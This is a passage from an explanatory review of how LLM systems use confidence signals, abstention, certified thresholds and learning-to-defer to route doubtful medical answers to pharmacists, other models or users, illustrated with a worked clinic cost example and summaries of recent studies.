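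Calibration can also improve while ranking stays about the same. Tang and Chen trained one version of a medical model to write its diagnosis as text and another to assign a probability to each option on a list. The second version had a calibration error of 0.08 on image classification, compared with 0.26 for the first, but its confidence separated right from wrong answers about as well as the first version's did. The comparison may somewhat favor the second version, because the researchers had to reconstruct the first version's probabilities from its token probabilities.

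AUROC is also limited as a guide to routing because it averages over all pairs of right and wrong answers. If the pharmacist can review only 100 cases a day, the clinic needs the errors to fall among the 100 lowest scores. Two signals with the same AUROC can put different numbers of errors in that group, so the clinic should also compare the error rates among the answers each signal would release.

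### Which signal works best?

Wang and Zhang compared 24 methods that need only text and found that none was best across all four models and four test settings. Methods that compared several candidate answers generally did well, as did methods that combined different signals.

Semantic entropy did best in a clinical comparison. *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) tested ten open models on 1,810 questions from eleven specialties. Most signals based on a single answer were poor at both calibration and ranking, while semantic entropy with ten samples was strong on both for nearly all the models. However, the questions had four answer options, so the researchers could group the samples by the option chosen. Free-text advice about ibuprofen would be harder to group. The quality of the signals also varied by specialty and by type of question, such as diagnosis or treatment.

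Token probabilities were a better signal in mathematics than in medicine. Yang and colleagues trained models to choose between attempting a question and delegating it. They compared how well several signals predicted which problems a small model could solve. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the lowest token probability in a single answer scored 0.76, agreement among five answers 0.78 and semantic entropy 0.75. The model trained to make the choice scored 0.80 without generating an answer first. Token probabilities may work better in mathematics because an answer usually has one correct form, so variation in wording affects them less.

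These results do not support a fixed ranking of signals. The medication line could reasonably start with agreement or semantic entropy if its model returns only text, and should also try a probe if it can read the model's activations. Either way, it would need to test the signal on its own questions, using answers that pharmacists have marked.

### Do models abstain when they can?

Separate signals would be less necessary if models declined the questions they were likely to get wrong. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this on medical multiple-choice questions, using their MedAbstain benchmark. Each question came in four versions, with or without an option to abstain and with or without the facts needed to answer it. They used GPT-4.1-mini to remove those facts.

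The researchers measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, which turns a model's probabilities into a set of plausible answers. A larger set means more uncertainty. They used 30% of the questions to find a cut-off that would keep the right answer in the set at least 90% of the time, then applied it to the rest. For example, if the cut-off keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2, a question whose four options have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.07 and 0.03 gets a set of two answers.

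Removing essential facts increased uncertainty much less than adding an option to abstain did. Part of the increase from the abstention option may be mechanical, because an extra option gives the set one more possible member. The small effect of missing facts is harder to dismiss as an artifact. Using larger models, including worked examples in the instructions, and asking the model to reason step by step each did little to improve abstention.

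Human reviewers then looked at some of the questions with missing facts and judged that the model should abstain on 77.55% of them. It abstained on only 13.16% of those. When it did abstain, the reviewers agreed 71.43% of the time. These percentages are consistent with a sample of just 49 questions, in which 38 called for abstention and the model abstained on 5 of those and 2 others. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but even with a large sampling error, the model would still fail to abstain in most of the cases where it should.

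*LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) tests models on medical questions with the correct answer removed and the option "I abstain" added. Its benchmark, MedQAbstain, presents abstention as a safety decision with consequences for a patient. The models still rarely abstained, even when they saw only the answer options and not the question.

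The German study found similar behaviour in models that judged other models' answers. Physicians could mark "abstain" if they lacked the expertise to judge an answer, and their median abstention rate rose from 2.68% on the easiest questions to 13.74% on the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two models closest to the physicians' judgments, never abstained in 19,000 ratings each. A model with broad medical knowledge may have less reason to abstain than a neurologist rating a question about skin disease, but Gemini 3 Flash disagreed with the physicians' majority on about 12% of the answers in the shared set and marked none of them as doubtful.

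Multiple-choice tests may exaggerate the problem. A model that has seen thousands of exam questions can reasonably be expected to treat one of the options as right, whereas a patient typing a question to the medication line offers no options. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) addresses part of this objection by telling models that there may be no valid option and that a wrong choice loses a mark. Models still chose invalid options, even on questions they had reliably answered when the right option was present. The gap between a model's original accuracy and its abstention rate ranged from 2.4 to 30.3 percentage points, so some models abstained almost as often as they had answered correctly.

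How often a model declines to answer also depends on the design of the test. *CLEAR* (2026) gave 17 models different ways to decline a medical question, including "None of the Above", "I don't know" and "I need assistance". How often they declined varied with the phrase, and they declined less when more plausible wrong answers were added. Step-by-step reasoning helped most of the models, unlike in MedAbstain. *AbstentionBench* (2025) had reported that models trained for reasoning did badly on unanswerable questions, including medical questions with missing context, so the effect of reasoning on abstention remains unsettled.

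Low abstention rates do not mean that models lack useful information about their own errors. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) models the chance of abstaining as

Pr(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β_C × confidence + β_D × difficulty)

where σ is an S-shaped function that converts any number into a probability and the β values come from the data. The fitted curve gives each model an implicit threshold, the confidence level at which it is equally likely to answer or abstain. The experiments indicate that models do use an internal measure of confidence to make this choice. A model can therefore have an informative signal and still abstain too rarely because its implicit threshold is too low. If the medication line's model had an implicit threshold of 0.3, it would answer almost every draft in the low band, where signal A gives a confidence of 0.75.

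### Moving the decision outside the model

A clinic can avoid this problem by reading the signal and applying its own threshold. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, compared this approach with training a model to abstain. Each trained model has one fixed level of coverage, so the researchers adjusted the outside threshold until both systems answered the same share of questions. They then split selective risk into parts:

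r(c) = r₀/c − G_ans − [(1 − c)/c] × G_dis

Here c is coverage and r₀ is the error rate before any answers are withheld. G_ans is the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong.

On the medication line, r₀ is 5%. Deferring the low band leaves coverage at 90%, and 25% of the deferred drafts are wrong. If the answers don't change, the risk is 0.05/0.9 − (0.1/0.9) × 0.25, or about 2.8%, as in the earlier table. If further training corrected nine errors among the 900 released drafts without adding new ones, G_ans would be 9/900 = 1%, and the risk would fall to about 1.8%.

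Zhang and colleagues applied this formula to three models and three sets of factual questions. Of the withheld answers, 59% were wrong when the signal was average token probability and 85% when it was semantic entropy. The second figure is slightly above the 84% for TruthRL, a leading method of training models to abstain. TruthRL still had a lower selective risk, mainly because its training had also improved the model's answers.

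The researchers therefore trained models for accuracy alone and used an outside signal to decide when to abstain. With a probe as the signal, selective risk averaged 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's at the same coverage, and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than that of two other training methods. The advantage over TruthRL came from the one reasoning model in the test, and TruthRL did slightly better on average with the other two. But the outside threshold was much easier to adjust. Retraining TruthRL with a different reward for abstaining changed coverage by less than five points in eight of nine settings.

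The models were small and answered trivia-style questions from memory, and about a quarter of the answers they released were still wrong. The experiment supports keeping the threshold outside the model, where a clinic can change it without retraining, but the models' error rates are far too high for medical advice.

### Errors that signals tend to miss

Probes and confidence tokens are more likely than repeated sampling to catch an error the model makes every time, but they also fail on some confident mistakes. Chuang and colleagues found that Self-REF was often overconfident in technical subjects and in law, where the model seemed familiar with the topic but missed fine distinctions. A checker from another model family may catch such an error if it does not make the same one.

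Consistency and confidence may not reveal an error caused by missing facts. If the ibuprofen patient does not mention her kidney disease, the model may give ten consistent answers that would suit most patients who typed the same question. High confidence could be justified for the question as written. *KnowGuard* (2025) argues that the usual methods measure the model's confidence when they should identify which evidence is missing. It uses a structured map of medical knowledge to look for that evidence before the system decides whether to abstain. The medication line could apply the same idea more simply by asking every patient who mentions ibuprofen about kidney disease, pregnancy and other medicines. Checking the patient's records would also help, but only if they were complete.

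Signals can also fail on unfamiliar cases. In an example Lange gave to Managed Healthcare Executive, a patient unlike those in the model's training data received the same confidence score as a textbook case. This is distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was tuned on and those it is used on. Such differences can be large even within medicine. In Testoni and Calixto's results, all ten models scored between 27% and 35% on speech and language pathology, where guessing would give 25%, although most got well over half the questions right in other specialties.

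A trained signal may need new examples when the questions change. Chuang and colleagues trained Self-REF on one set of science questions and tested it on a broader set covering 57 subjects. Llama 3 8B had to pass 70% of the questions to the larger model to match its performance, compared with about 40% when trained on the broader set. For Mistral 7B, the share rose only from 70% to 75%. Chuang and colleagues call the loss slight, but in a clinic where pharmacists handle the deferred cases, the increase for Llama would give them about 75% more cases.

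Changing the model can weaken a signal even if the questions stay the same. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, training for accuracy raised the share of right answers by 2.4 to 5.9 percentage points in every setting. But on Llama 3.1 8B, token probabilities and semantic entropy often became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A probe held up better because the researchers retrained it on the new model's activations. The medication line should therefore retest its signal after every model update, even when the new model makes fewer mistakes.

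## When should the system answer, and when should it defer?

To set a threshold for its confidence signal, a clinic needs to know how much harm an error does, how many resources a review takes, and how often its experts make mistakes.

### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that the model's draft is wrong, and e the probability that the expert would get the same question wrong. Let w be the cost of a wrong answer and v the cost of a review. Sending the draft costs p × w on average. Deferring costs v for the review plus e × w for the expert's own errors. Deferral is therefore cheaper when

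pw > v + ew

Dividing by w gives p > e + v/w. The system should therefore defer only when the model is worse than the expert by a large enough margin to justify the review.

Suppose the clinic's pharmacists err on 4% of questions in every band. (Real accuracy may vary with the difficulty of a case and how it reaches the pharmacist.) Sending them every question would cut errors from 25 to 4 in the low band and from 18 to 8 in the middle band, but raise them from 7 to 28 in the high band. The table adds an invented cost of $15 per review and two invented figures for the cost of an error.

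| Bands deferred | Reviews | Total errors | Daily cost at $1,000 per error | Daily cost at $200 per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| Low | 100 | 29 | $30,500 | $7,300 |
| Low and middle | 300 | 19 | $23,500 | $8,300 |
| All | 1,000 | 40 | $55,000 | $23,000 |

If an error costs $1,000, the cut-off is an error probability of 0.04 + 15/1,000 = 5.5%, so the clinic should defer both lower bands. At $200 per error, the cut-off rises to 0.04 + 15/200 = 11.5%, and the clinic should defer only the low band.

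The clinic needs only a rough estimate of what an error costs. Deferring the middle band is worthwhile if an error costs more than 15/(0.09 − 0.04) = $300, and deferring the low band is worthwhile above about $71. Deferring the high band is not worthwhile at any error cost, because it would add 21 errors a day, assuming that the pharmacists' errors are at least as serious as the model's. The clinic could also assign a higher cost to errors about blood thinners than to errors about antacids, and the cost of a review may rise as the pharmacists' queue grows.

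*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) uses the same kind of input to choose between models, with dollar prices for an error, a delay and a refusal to answer. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, estimated such prices for content moderation. They calculated the cost of a review by multiplying review time by reviewers' hourly pay, and based the cost of an error on the revenue a business loses when customers leave. A review cost about 64% as much as an error, compared with 1.5% in the clinic's more expensive case. They tried thresholds between 0.35 and 0.70 on held-out examples and kept the one with the lowest cost. Their cost formula is flawed because it charges for every error the system misses and also gives a credit for every error it catches, which in effect doubles the price of an error.

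In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive a simpler rule, in which the system answers only if its confidence is at least 1 − v/w. They treat the human's decision as correct by definition, so e is zero. For the clinic, where v is $15 and w is $1,000, the threshold would be 98.5%. The clinic would then pay $15 to send a draft with a 3% chance of being wrong to a pharmacist with a 4% chance of being wrong.

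They also prove that a constant bias in the confidence scores raises the expected cost, and a larger bias raises it further. On the medication line, the 5.5% cut-off corresponds to a confidence of 0.945. If the signal overstated every draft's confidence by 0.04, the middle band would score 0.95 instead of 0.91, the system would release it, and the daily cost would rise from $23,500 to $30,500. An overcautious signal can also raise the cost. If the signal understated confidence by 0.05, the high band would score 0.94 and the system would send every draft to the pharmacists, which would cost $55,000 a day, more than having no pharmacists at all.

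### Can the model apply the rule itself?

Current evidence suggests that a clinic should not let a model decide when to defer, even if its instructions describe the consequences of errors and deferrals. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told eight models how accurate their predictions were likely to be on tasks such as loan approval, then asked them to act or escalate. The estimated accuracy at which a model would escalate half the time was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same developer. Two other models were so cautious that their estimates exceeded 100%. Neither size nor model family predicted this threshold.

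The models made better choices when told that an error carried four times the penalty of an escalation, especially if they could also reason at length. With both changes, GPT-5-mini's share of penalty-minimising choices rose from 64.7% to 87.1%. Fine-tuning a small Qwen model to write out the calculation raised its share to nearly 100%, but only when the prompt stated the accuracy. Otherwise the model made up a figure, and its share fell to about 84%. A line of ordinary code could do the same multiplication, and the clinic would still have to estimate the accuracy, which is harder.

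*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models defer to an expert even when doing so guarantees a lower score than answering themselves. A correct answer earned one point, whether it came from the model or the expert, and a wrong answer from the model earned 0. At the highest setting, waiting for the expert subtracted 1.5 points, so deferring scored at most −0.5 even when the expert was right. Seven open-weight models still consulted the expert in 20.8% to 94.1% of cases. In a wider comparison of 46 models, 16 clearly did so more than half the time.

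The models compared numbers well but often failed to apply the rule. All seven could pick the larger of two numbers at least 98.5% of the time, but when given the accuracies and costs, they chose the better action in only 58.5% to 69.0% of trials. When the researchers supplied the two expected scores, this rose to between 83.4% and 99.7%. However, adding a table of such scores to real questions made the models' own answers less accurate.

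You et al. then kept the models' answers unchanged and used an outside program to apply the rule. On 2,000 trivia questions, this earned 0.180 to 0.273 more points per question than the models' own choices. However, using each model's average accuracy worked just as well as using its confidence on each question. In this test, the gain came from applying the rule consistently, and question-level confidence added no measurable benefit.

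### Learning to defer

The clinic's calculation used the same error rate for every pharmacist and every question. Learning to defer instead estimates an error rate for each case from data on the model's errors and the expert's.

Mozannar and Sontag start from a system loss, which counts the errors of whichever party answers:

L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 1} ]

Here h(x) is the model's answer to case x, m is the expert's answer, and y is the correct answer. The router r(x) equals 1 if the system defers and 0 otherwise, and 1{…} equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The first part counts the model's errors on the cases it keeps, and the second counts the expert's errors on the cases it receives. The second part can also include a consultation fee, expressed as a fraction of the cost of an error. If an error costs $1,000 and a review costs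 $15, the fee is 0.015. The policy with the lowest loss is then the cost rule again, with p and e estimated separately for each case.

A computer cannot easily train on this loss directly. Standard training adjusts a model in small steps that each reduce the loss a little, whereas a count of errors stays flat and then jumps. Mozannar and Sontag therefore use a surrogate, a smooth loss that leads to the same decisions. The model gives a score to each possible answer and one more score to deferring. A softmax, which converts scores into positive shares that add up to 1, gives a share q for each option. The loss on one training case is

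L_CE = −log q_y − 1{m = y} · log q_defer

The first term is the usual loss for training a classifier. It is small when the right answer has a large share, so minimizing it trains the model to answer correctly. The second term is small when deferring has a large share, and it applies only when the expert got the case right. In those cases, training pushes towards both the right answer and deferring, which compete for the same total share. Otherwise, training pushes only towards the right answer.

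In the clinic example, suppose each question has two possible answers and the pharmacist is right 96% of the time. When the loss is as low as possible, each answer's share is its probability of being right divided by 1.96, and the share for deferring is 0.96/1.96 = 0.490. In the low band, the model's best answer has a share of 0.75/1.96 = 0.383, which is below the share for deferring, so the system defers. In the high band, the best answer's share is 0.99/1.96 = 0.505, so the system answers.

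Mozannar and Sontag proved that their surrogate loss is consistent, meaning the scores that minimise it always lead to the same decisions as the best possible policy. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any pattern, so it does not show how close a real model will come to that policy after training on a few thousand cases.

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) therefore look for guarantees that account for the model's limits. One is realizable consistency, which means that minimising the surrogate loss leads to an error-free model and router whenever such a pair exists within the chosen type. The Mozannar–Sontag surrogate lacks this property. Another is a consistency bound, which limits how far the system's error rate can be from the best possible when the surrogate loss is close to its minimum. Mao and colleagues built a loss with both properties, but on four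 image collections it improved accuracy by less than half a percentage point over the better of two older methods, though the stronger guarantees may matter more in other settings.

Training the model and the router together can improve accuracy, because the model can concentrate on cases that the expert gets wrong. With only 2,000 training images, Mozannar and Sontag's joint method reached 70.12% accuracy, compared with 62.33% for two separately trained networks, one for the task and one to predict when the expert would be right.

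A clinic that buys access to a language model usually cannot train it this way, and free-text advice has no fixed list of answers to score. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) describes a two-stage version for such cases, in which the predictor stays fixed and only the router learns. The router needs to know what each choice would have cost on past cases, and it can work with any kind of answer that someone is able to mark. With a score s₁ for sending the draft and s₂ for deferring, the version of Mao and colleagues uses the loss

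c₁ · log(1 + exp(s₁ − s₂)) + c₂ · log(1 + exp(s₂ − s₁))

where c₁ is the cost of sending the draft and c₂ the cost of deferring. A costly draft makes the first term heavy, and training lowers s₁ in response. On the medication line at $1,000 per error, c₁ is 1 for a wrong draft and 0 for a right one, while c₂ is 1.015 if the pharmacist errs and 0.015 otherwise. In the middle band these average 0.09 and 0.055, so the router learns to defer. In the high band they average 0.01 and 0.055, and it learns to send the draft.

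The data this formula needs are hard to collect. In ordinary operation, pharmacists answer only the questions the system defers, so the clinic never learns how they would have done on the high band. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) describes this setting, where outcomes are visible for every case but the expert's answer is visible only after someone pays for it. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) notes that the consistency proofs generally assume such data are available, with no budget for collecting them. The clinic could have pharmacists answer a random sample from every band without seeing the drafts. Mozannar and Sontag tested a way to get more use from such a sample. They trained a model on 5,000 images with human labels to predict when people would err, then used its predictions on the 50,000 images without human labels. The combined system was right 96.29% of the time,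 versus 95.09% for a method that compared separate confidence scores.

### Several experts with different fees

With more than one expert, the system adds each expert's fee to the expected cost of an error and picks the expert with the lowest total. If the clinic's pharmacist charges $15 and errs 4% of the time, a typical deferred question costs 0.04 × $1,000 + $15 = $55. With a kidney specialist who charges $60 and errs 1% of the time, it costs $70, so the pharmacist is the better choice. But if the pharmacist errs on 12% of kidney questions, those questions cost $135 each with the pharmacist and should go to the specialist.

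*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil et al., 2026) extends this comparison to information that the system can buy for the expert. The system chooses both the expert and the information before seeing what the information contains. Suppose the clinic could retrieve a recent kidney test for $5, which would cut the pharmacist's error rate on these questions from 12% to 3%. The total would fall to $30 + $15 + $5 = $50, and the pharmacist would again be the better choice. The information is worth buying only if it would reduce the expected cost of the expert's errors by more than its fee.

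Adding experts can also make a consistent surrogate harder to train. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, trace the problem to the softmax, which divides one total among all the answers and experts. With one pharmacist who is right 96% of the time, a high-band answer scores 0.505 and deferral scores 0.490. With ten equally good pharmacists, the divisor grows to 1 + 10 × 0.96 = 10.6, and the scores fall to 0.093 for the model's answer and 0.091 for deferring to any one pharmacist. The best decision is the same, but the router has to learn a much smaller difference. An earlier fix rewards only the top-scoring expert among those who were right, which can push down the scores of specialists who are rarely needed. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues instead give each expert a separate score between 0 and 1, so raising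 one expert's score does not lower another's.

The two-stage guarantees also weaken when there are more than two choices. Mao and colleagues then prove realizable consistency only if at most one choice is right in each case. That assumption would fail for most questions in a clinic, because the model and the pharmacists would both have the right answer.

### Certifying a threshold

So far the error rate in each band has been known. A real clinic has to estimate it from drafts that pharmacists have marked, and a threshold can look safe by luck on a few hundred drafts.

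Uddin and Bauer (2026), in *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, a paper from a student workshop, show how to allow for this. They route questions between a cheap model and an expensive one, and call it a violation when the cheap model answers wrongly a question that the expensive one would have got right. The violation rate at threshold t is

V(t) = Pr(violation | score ≥ t)

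The user sets a tolerance α, the highest acceptable violation rate, and a risk δ of exceeding it. For each possible threshold, the method counts how many labelled cases outside the training data fall above it, and how many of those are violations. It then computes a Clopper–Pearson upper bound, the highest true violation rate at which a count this low would still have at least probability δ. The method chooses the lowest threshold whose bound is at most α, because this lets the cheap model answer the most questions. If no threshold qualifies, every question goes to the expensive model.

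When a sample of n cases contains no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. If the true error rate is u, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − u)ⁿ, and this equals 5% when u is about 3/n. No errors in 300 cases therefore supports a claim that the error rate is at most about 1%. The table gives the 95% upper bound for samples that contain errors.

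| Drafts marked | Errors found | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.7% |
| 3,000 | 30 | 1.4% |

The clinic's high band has a true error rate of 1%, so a sample of 300 would typically contain about three errors and could not support a limit of 2%. A sample of 1,000 probably could, but would take the pharmacists 50 hours to mark. No sample size could support a limit of 1% for this band, except by luck.

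Uddin and Bauer compared their method with the usual practice of picking the lowest threshold that keeps violations within the tolerance on a validation set. On school mathematics problems with a tolerance of 30%, the usual practice let the cheap model answer 59.6% of questions, but the violation rate was 31.7%. Their certified threshold kept the rate to 28.0%, but the cheap model answered only 36.7% of questions. On a broad knowledge test with a tolerance of 20%, both methods stayed within the tolerance. These tolerances are far too loose for medical advice, and the models, Mixtral-8x7B and an early GPT-4, are old. The experiment is useful mainly for showing how many fewer questions the cheap model answers when the threshold is certified.

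A question that both models get wrong does not count as a violation, so the error rate among the cheap model's answers can be well above α. The medication line would do better to count every wrong draft it releases. The Clopper–Pearson bound is exact only for a threshold chosen in advance, and searching through many thresholds makes it more likely that one will pass by chance. Uddin and Bauer rely on the violation rate falling steadily as the threshold rises, which it did in more than 99% of steps. They also point to a stricter search that does not need this condition.

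More labels can reduce both errors and deferrals. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies a model that compares pairs of AI answers and escalates the uncertain comparisons. When the number of labelled cases used to set the threshold rose from 96 to 384, the median share of escalated cases fell from 32% to 13%, and the error rate fell from 5.2% to 2.9%. If deferrals on the medication line fell by a similar amount, there would be 190 fewer reviews a day, and within two days the reviews saved would outnumber the 288 extra labels.

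### When future cases differ from past ones

A certified threshold is valid only if future cases resemble the labelled ones. The formal condition is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new cases together would not change their joint distribution. If the clinic starts serving a dialysis unit or its supplier updates the model, the certificate no longer applies, no matter how many drafts the pharmacists labelled.

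Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) show in *False Floors* how such a change can alter the conclusion about a whole system. They studied safety routers, which send each request to whichever of several models seems least likely to respond harmfully. Evaluators usually compare a router with the best single model. They can choose that model by its performance on earlier data, as a real operator would have to, or in hindsight from the test results.

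Bhatti and Vaddina used 393 harmful requests to test routers on categories of request that were absent from the training data. Routing between two models produced harmful output for 22.3% of requests on average. That rate was 3.55 percentage points higher than that of the best model in hindsight (18.7%), but 0.71 points lower than that of the model chosen from earlier data (23.0%).

The change in categories caused most of this gap. When the researchers split the requests at random, so that training and test data covered the same categories, choosing in hindsight lowered the single model's rate by only about 0.3 points, compared with 4.5 points when the categories differed. The router also predicted harmful output better in familiar categories, with an AUROC of 0.86 under the random split and 0.65 with unfamiliar categories.

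The fairer comparison is weak evidence for routing, even though it favours the router. The median difference was zero, and 98.2% of the average gain came from picking a better single model for all the requests in a test, rather than from choosing a model for each request. The size of the effect also varied. Only three of seven collections of safety tests met the criterion Bhatti and Vaddina set in advance, and on one large routing benchmark, choosing in hindsight made no difference when all 20 models were available.

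The clinic has the same choice of baseline for its medication line. At $1,000 per error, releasing everything costs $50,000 a day and deferring everything costs $55,000, so one unusual month could change which is cheaper. The clinic should use past data to choose between them. It should also test its threshold on kinds of question that it didn't use to set the threshold, such as all questions about one class of drugs, because a random split would hide failures on new kinds of question.

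### Thresholds that fail particular groups

A threshold can meet its target on average while failing a small group of patients. Suppose that 35 of the 700 drafts in the high band are for patients with kidney disease, and that these contain 4 of the band's 7 errors. Their error rate is 11.4%, compared with less than 0.5% for the rest of the band. At $1,000 per error, the cost rule would defer all 35, but the clinic releases them because the band as a whole has an error rate of 1%. Uddin and Bauer's guarantee would not prevent this, because it covers the released cases as a whole. The clinic would need to certify the group separately, and even if pharmacists marked 35 such drafts in a month and found no errors, the clinic could only bound the group's error rate at about 8%.

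*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) found a related problem in models that use intensive-care patients' records and chest X-rays to detect 25 conditions. These models are specialised classifiers, not language models, but they use the same kind of confidence threshold. The main model, MedFuse, had an average calibration error of only 2.1%, but the error was 49.2% among patients who had the condition in question.

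For one group of respiratory conditions, the overall error was 0.7%, but the error among affected patients was 92%. These figures fit a model that gives almost everyone a low probability of having the condition, which makes it right about most people but confidently wrong about most of those who are ill. Part of the 92% comes from how the error is measured, because even a well-calibrated model will give many patients with a rare condition a low probability. Even so, a system that defers only when its confidence is low would answer these cases itself instead of sending them to a doctor.

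Deferring the uncertain cases worsened MedFuse's results on the rest, when it should have improved them. Average AUROC fell from 0.739 on all cases to 0.705 across the range of thresholds, and results tended to be worst for the conditions with the worst calibration among affected patients. Giving rare conditions more weight in training improved that calibration, but the benefit for deferral was inconsistent across conditions and rarely statistically significant. The study used data from a single benchmark, so other hospitals might see a different pattern.

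Deferring to a fairer expert can make the combined system less fair than the classifier alone. Mozannar and Sontag tested a classifier for offensive tweets that wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English more often than others, with a gap of 0.226 between the two false-positive rates. They paired it with a simulated expert whose gap was only 0.03. When the system decided whether to defer by comparing their confidence, the gap grew to 0.449. This can happen if the system passes one group's difficult cases to the expert and leaves the other group's with the classifier.

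The clinic can set a separate threshold for each group it knows about, since error rates at similar confidence can differ between sets of cases. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, when the judge's confidence was 0.9 or more, it was wrong on 2.1% of comparisons in one test collection and 6.5% in another. Separate thresholds need enough labels from every group, and these take longest to collect for the rarest conditions. The thresholds also cannot protect a patient whose group is unknown to the system, such as the ibuprofen patient with undisclosed kidney disease.

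## Should a doubtful case go to a person, another model or back to the user?

When the medication line holds back a doubtful draft, the patient still needs a reply. The system can send her question to the pharmacist or to a stronger or more specialised model. It can also ask her for a missing fact, or give her a safe default, a fixed instruction such as "call an ambulance" that makes sense whatever the exact diagnosis is.

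| Destination | What it can add | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified person | Professional judgement, access to records, a conversation with the patient | Slow, expensive and sometimes wrong |
| Another model | More knowledge or different strengths, within seconds | Sees the same message and may repeat the same error |
| User | Facts that only the patient knows | May not know the answer, and cannot check the final advice |
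| Safe default | Immediate protection without a diagnosis | Leaves the question unanswered and causes false alarms |

The best choice depends on why the draft is doubtful. Suppose 10 of the 25 wrong drafts in the low band are wrong because the patient left out a fact, and 15 because the model lacked knowledge of the drug. A second model with perfect drug knowledge could correct the 15 but not the other 10, because it would receive the same incomplete messages. Asking patients for the missing facts could correct those 10 at most. A pharmacist could in principle correct all 25, but each review costs $15. The clinic could therefore ask the patient first, then apply the cost rule to any draft that is still doubtful after the reply.

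### Two models and a person in a chain

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Fail Fast, or Ask*, tested handovers to a human expert on 500 of the hardest problems in MATH, a standard set of mathematics questions. In their simpler system, a reasoning model attempts every problem, writing out long working before it answers. The expert then receives the problems with the longest working. To defer 10% of problems, the system sets its cut-off at the 90th percentile of working length.

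Qwen3 235B-A22B alone got 2.8% of the problems wrong, or 14 of the 500. Deferring the 7.5% with the longest reasoning, about 38 problems, cut the error rate among the rest to less than 1%, so at least ten of the 14 errors were among the deferred problems. For DeepSeek R1, accuracy rose from 94% to 97% as deferrals rose to 20%, and most of the gain came from the first 7.5%. The method brought no gain for OpenAI's o3. Zellinger and Thomson suspect that OpenAI's tuning of the reasoning process weakened the link between length and error, so a clinic would have to check that link for its own model.

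In the full system, a faster model, Llama 3.1 405B, answers first and estimates the probability that its answer is true. If the estimate is high, the system releases the answer, and if it is intermediate, the reasoning model takes over. Problems with the lowest estimates go straight to the person (the "fail fast" of the title), which avoids waiting for a reasoning model that would probably defer them anyway.

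Deferral cut errors from 3% to under 1% in the simpler system, with one model and one person, but the faster chain gave up much of that gain. Llama alone got 30.6% of the problems wrong. When it handled 60% of them without Qwen3's help, response times fell by 38%, but accuracy on the answered problems, averaged across deferral rates from 0% to 20%, fell from 99% to 93%.

The time savings were also smaller than a simple calculation suggests. If Llama handles a share u of the problems alone, the expected time per problem is

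L = L_fast + (1 − u) × L_reasoning

Llama took 12.4 seconds on average and Qwen3 took 125.9. If Llama passes half the problems to Qwen3 (u = 0.5), the chain should take 12.4 + 0.5 × 125.9 ≈ 75 seconds, 40% less time than Qwen3 alone. The actual reduction was 28%, because Llama had handled the easy problems and Qwen3 took longer than its usual average on the hard ones. Zellinger and Thomson call this latency drag.

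Results on mathematics probably overstate how well the method works elsewhere. A MATH problem contains every fact needed to solve it, and a harder problem usually takes more steps, so lengthy working is a natural sign that the answer may be wrong. The ibuprofen question is short and familiar, and nothing in it would prompt lengthy working from a model that lacks information about the patient's kidney disease. The model's wrong answer would therefore pass the length test.

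Zellinger and Thomson also assume that the human expert answers instantly and is always right. Qwen3 had already solved about three quarters of the deferred problems, so the system would do worse than the model alone if the expert got more than about a quarter of them wrong. People might well fail that often on the hardest problems in the set, and separate evidence is needed on how well clinicians handle deferred cases.

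### When a second model adds something

A second model is most useful when its strengths differ from the first one's. *L2D-Clinical* used BioBERT, a small model trained on biomedical text, as the first model and GPT-5-nano as the second to find sentences that report a harmful drug reaction. BioBERT's flags were right 94% of the time, but it missed 12% of the reactions. GPT-5-nano missed 5%, but only 78% of its flags were right.

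A simple statistical model selected which sentences to defer, using 18 features that included how evenly BioBERT spread its probabilities, sentence length and phrases such as "caused by". BioBERT did well on explicit phrases like that one and worse on hedged wording such as "may be related to the medication".

The system deferred 7% of 500 test sentences. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flags that were correct with the share of reactions found, rose from 0.911 for BioBERT alone to 0.928. Deferring the same share of sentences at random lowered F1 to 0.903, so the choice of sentences mattered. The gain was small, with accuracy rising from 94.8% to 95.8%, or five more correct sentences.

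The second task was to judge from hospital discharge summaries whether a drug had helped, harmed or done neither. In 279 test cases, a similar small model made 15 errors and GPT-5-nano made nine, while the combined system made four and deferred only 16.8% of cases. The test was easier than real records would be, because GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 supplied the reference labels and the researchers kept only the 84% of cases on which the two agreed. This removed many of the ambiguous cases, which a clinic would most want to route well.

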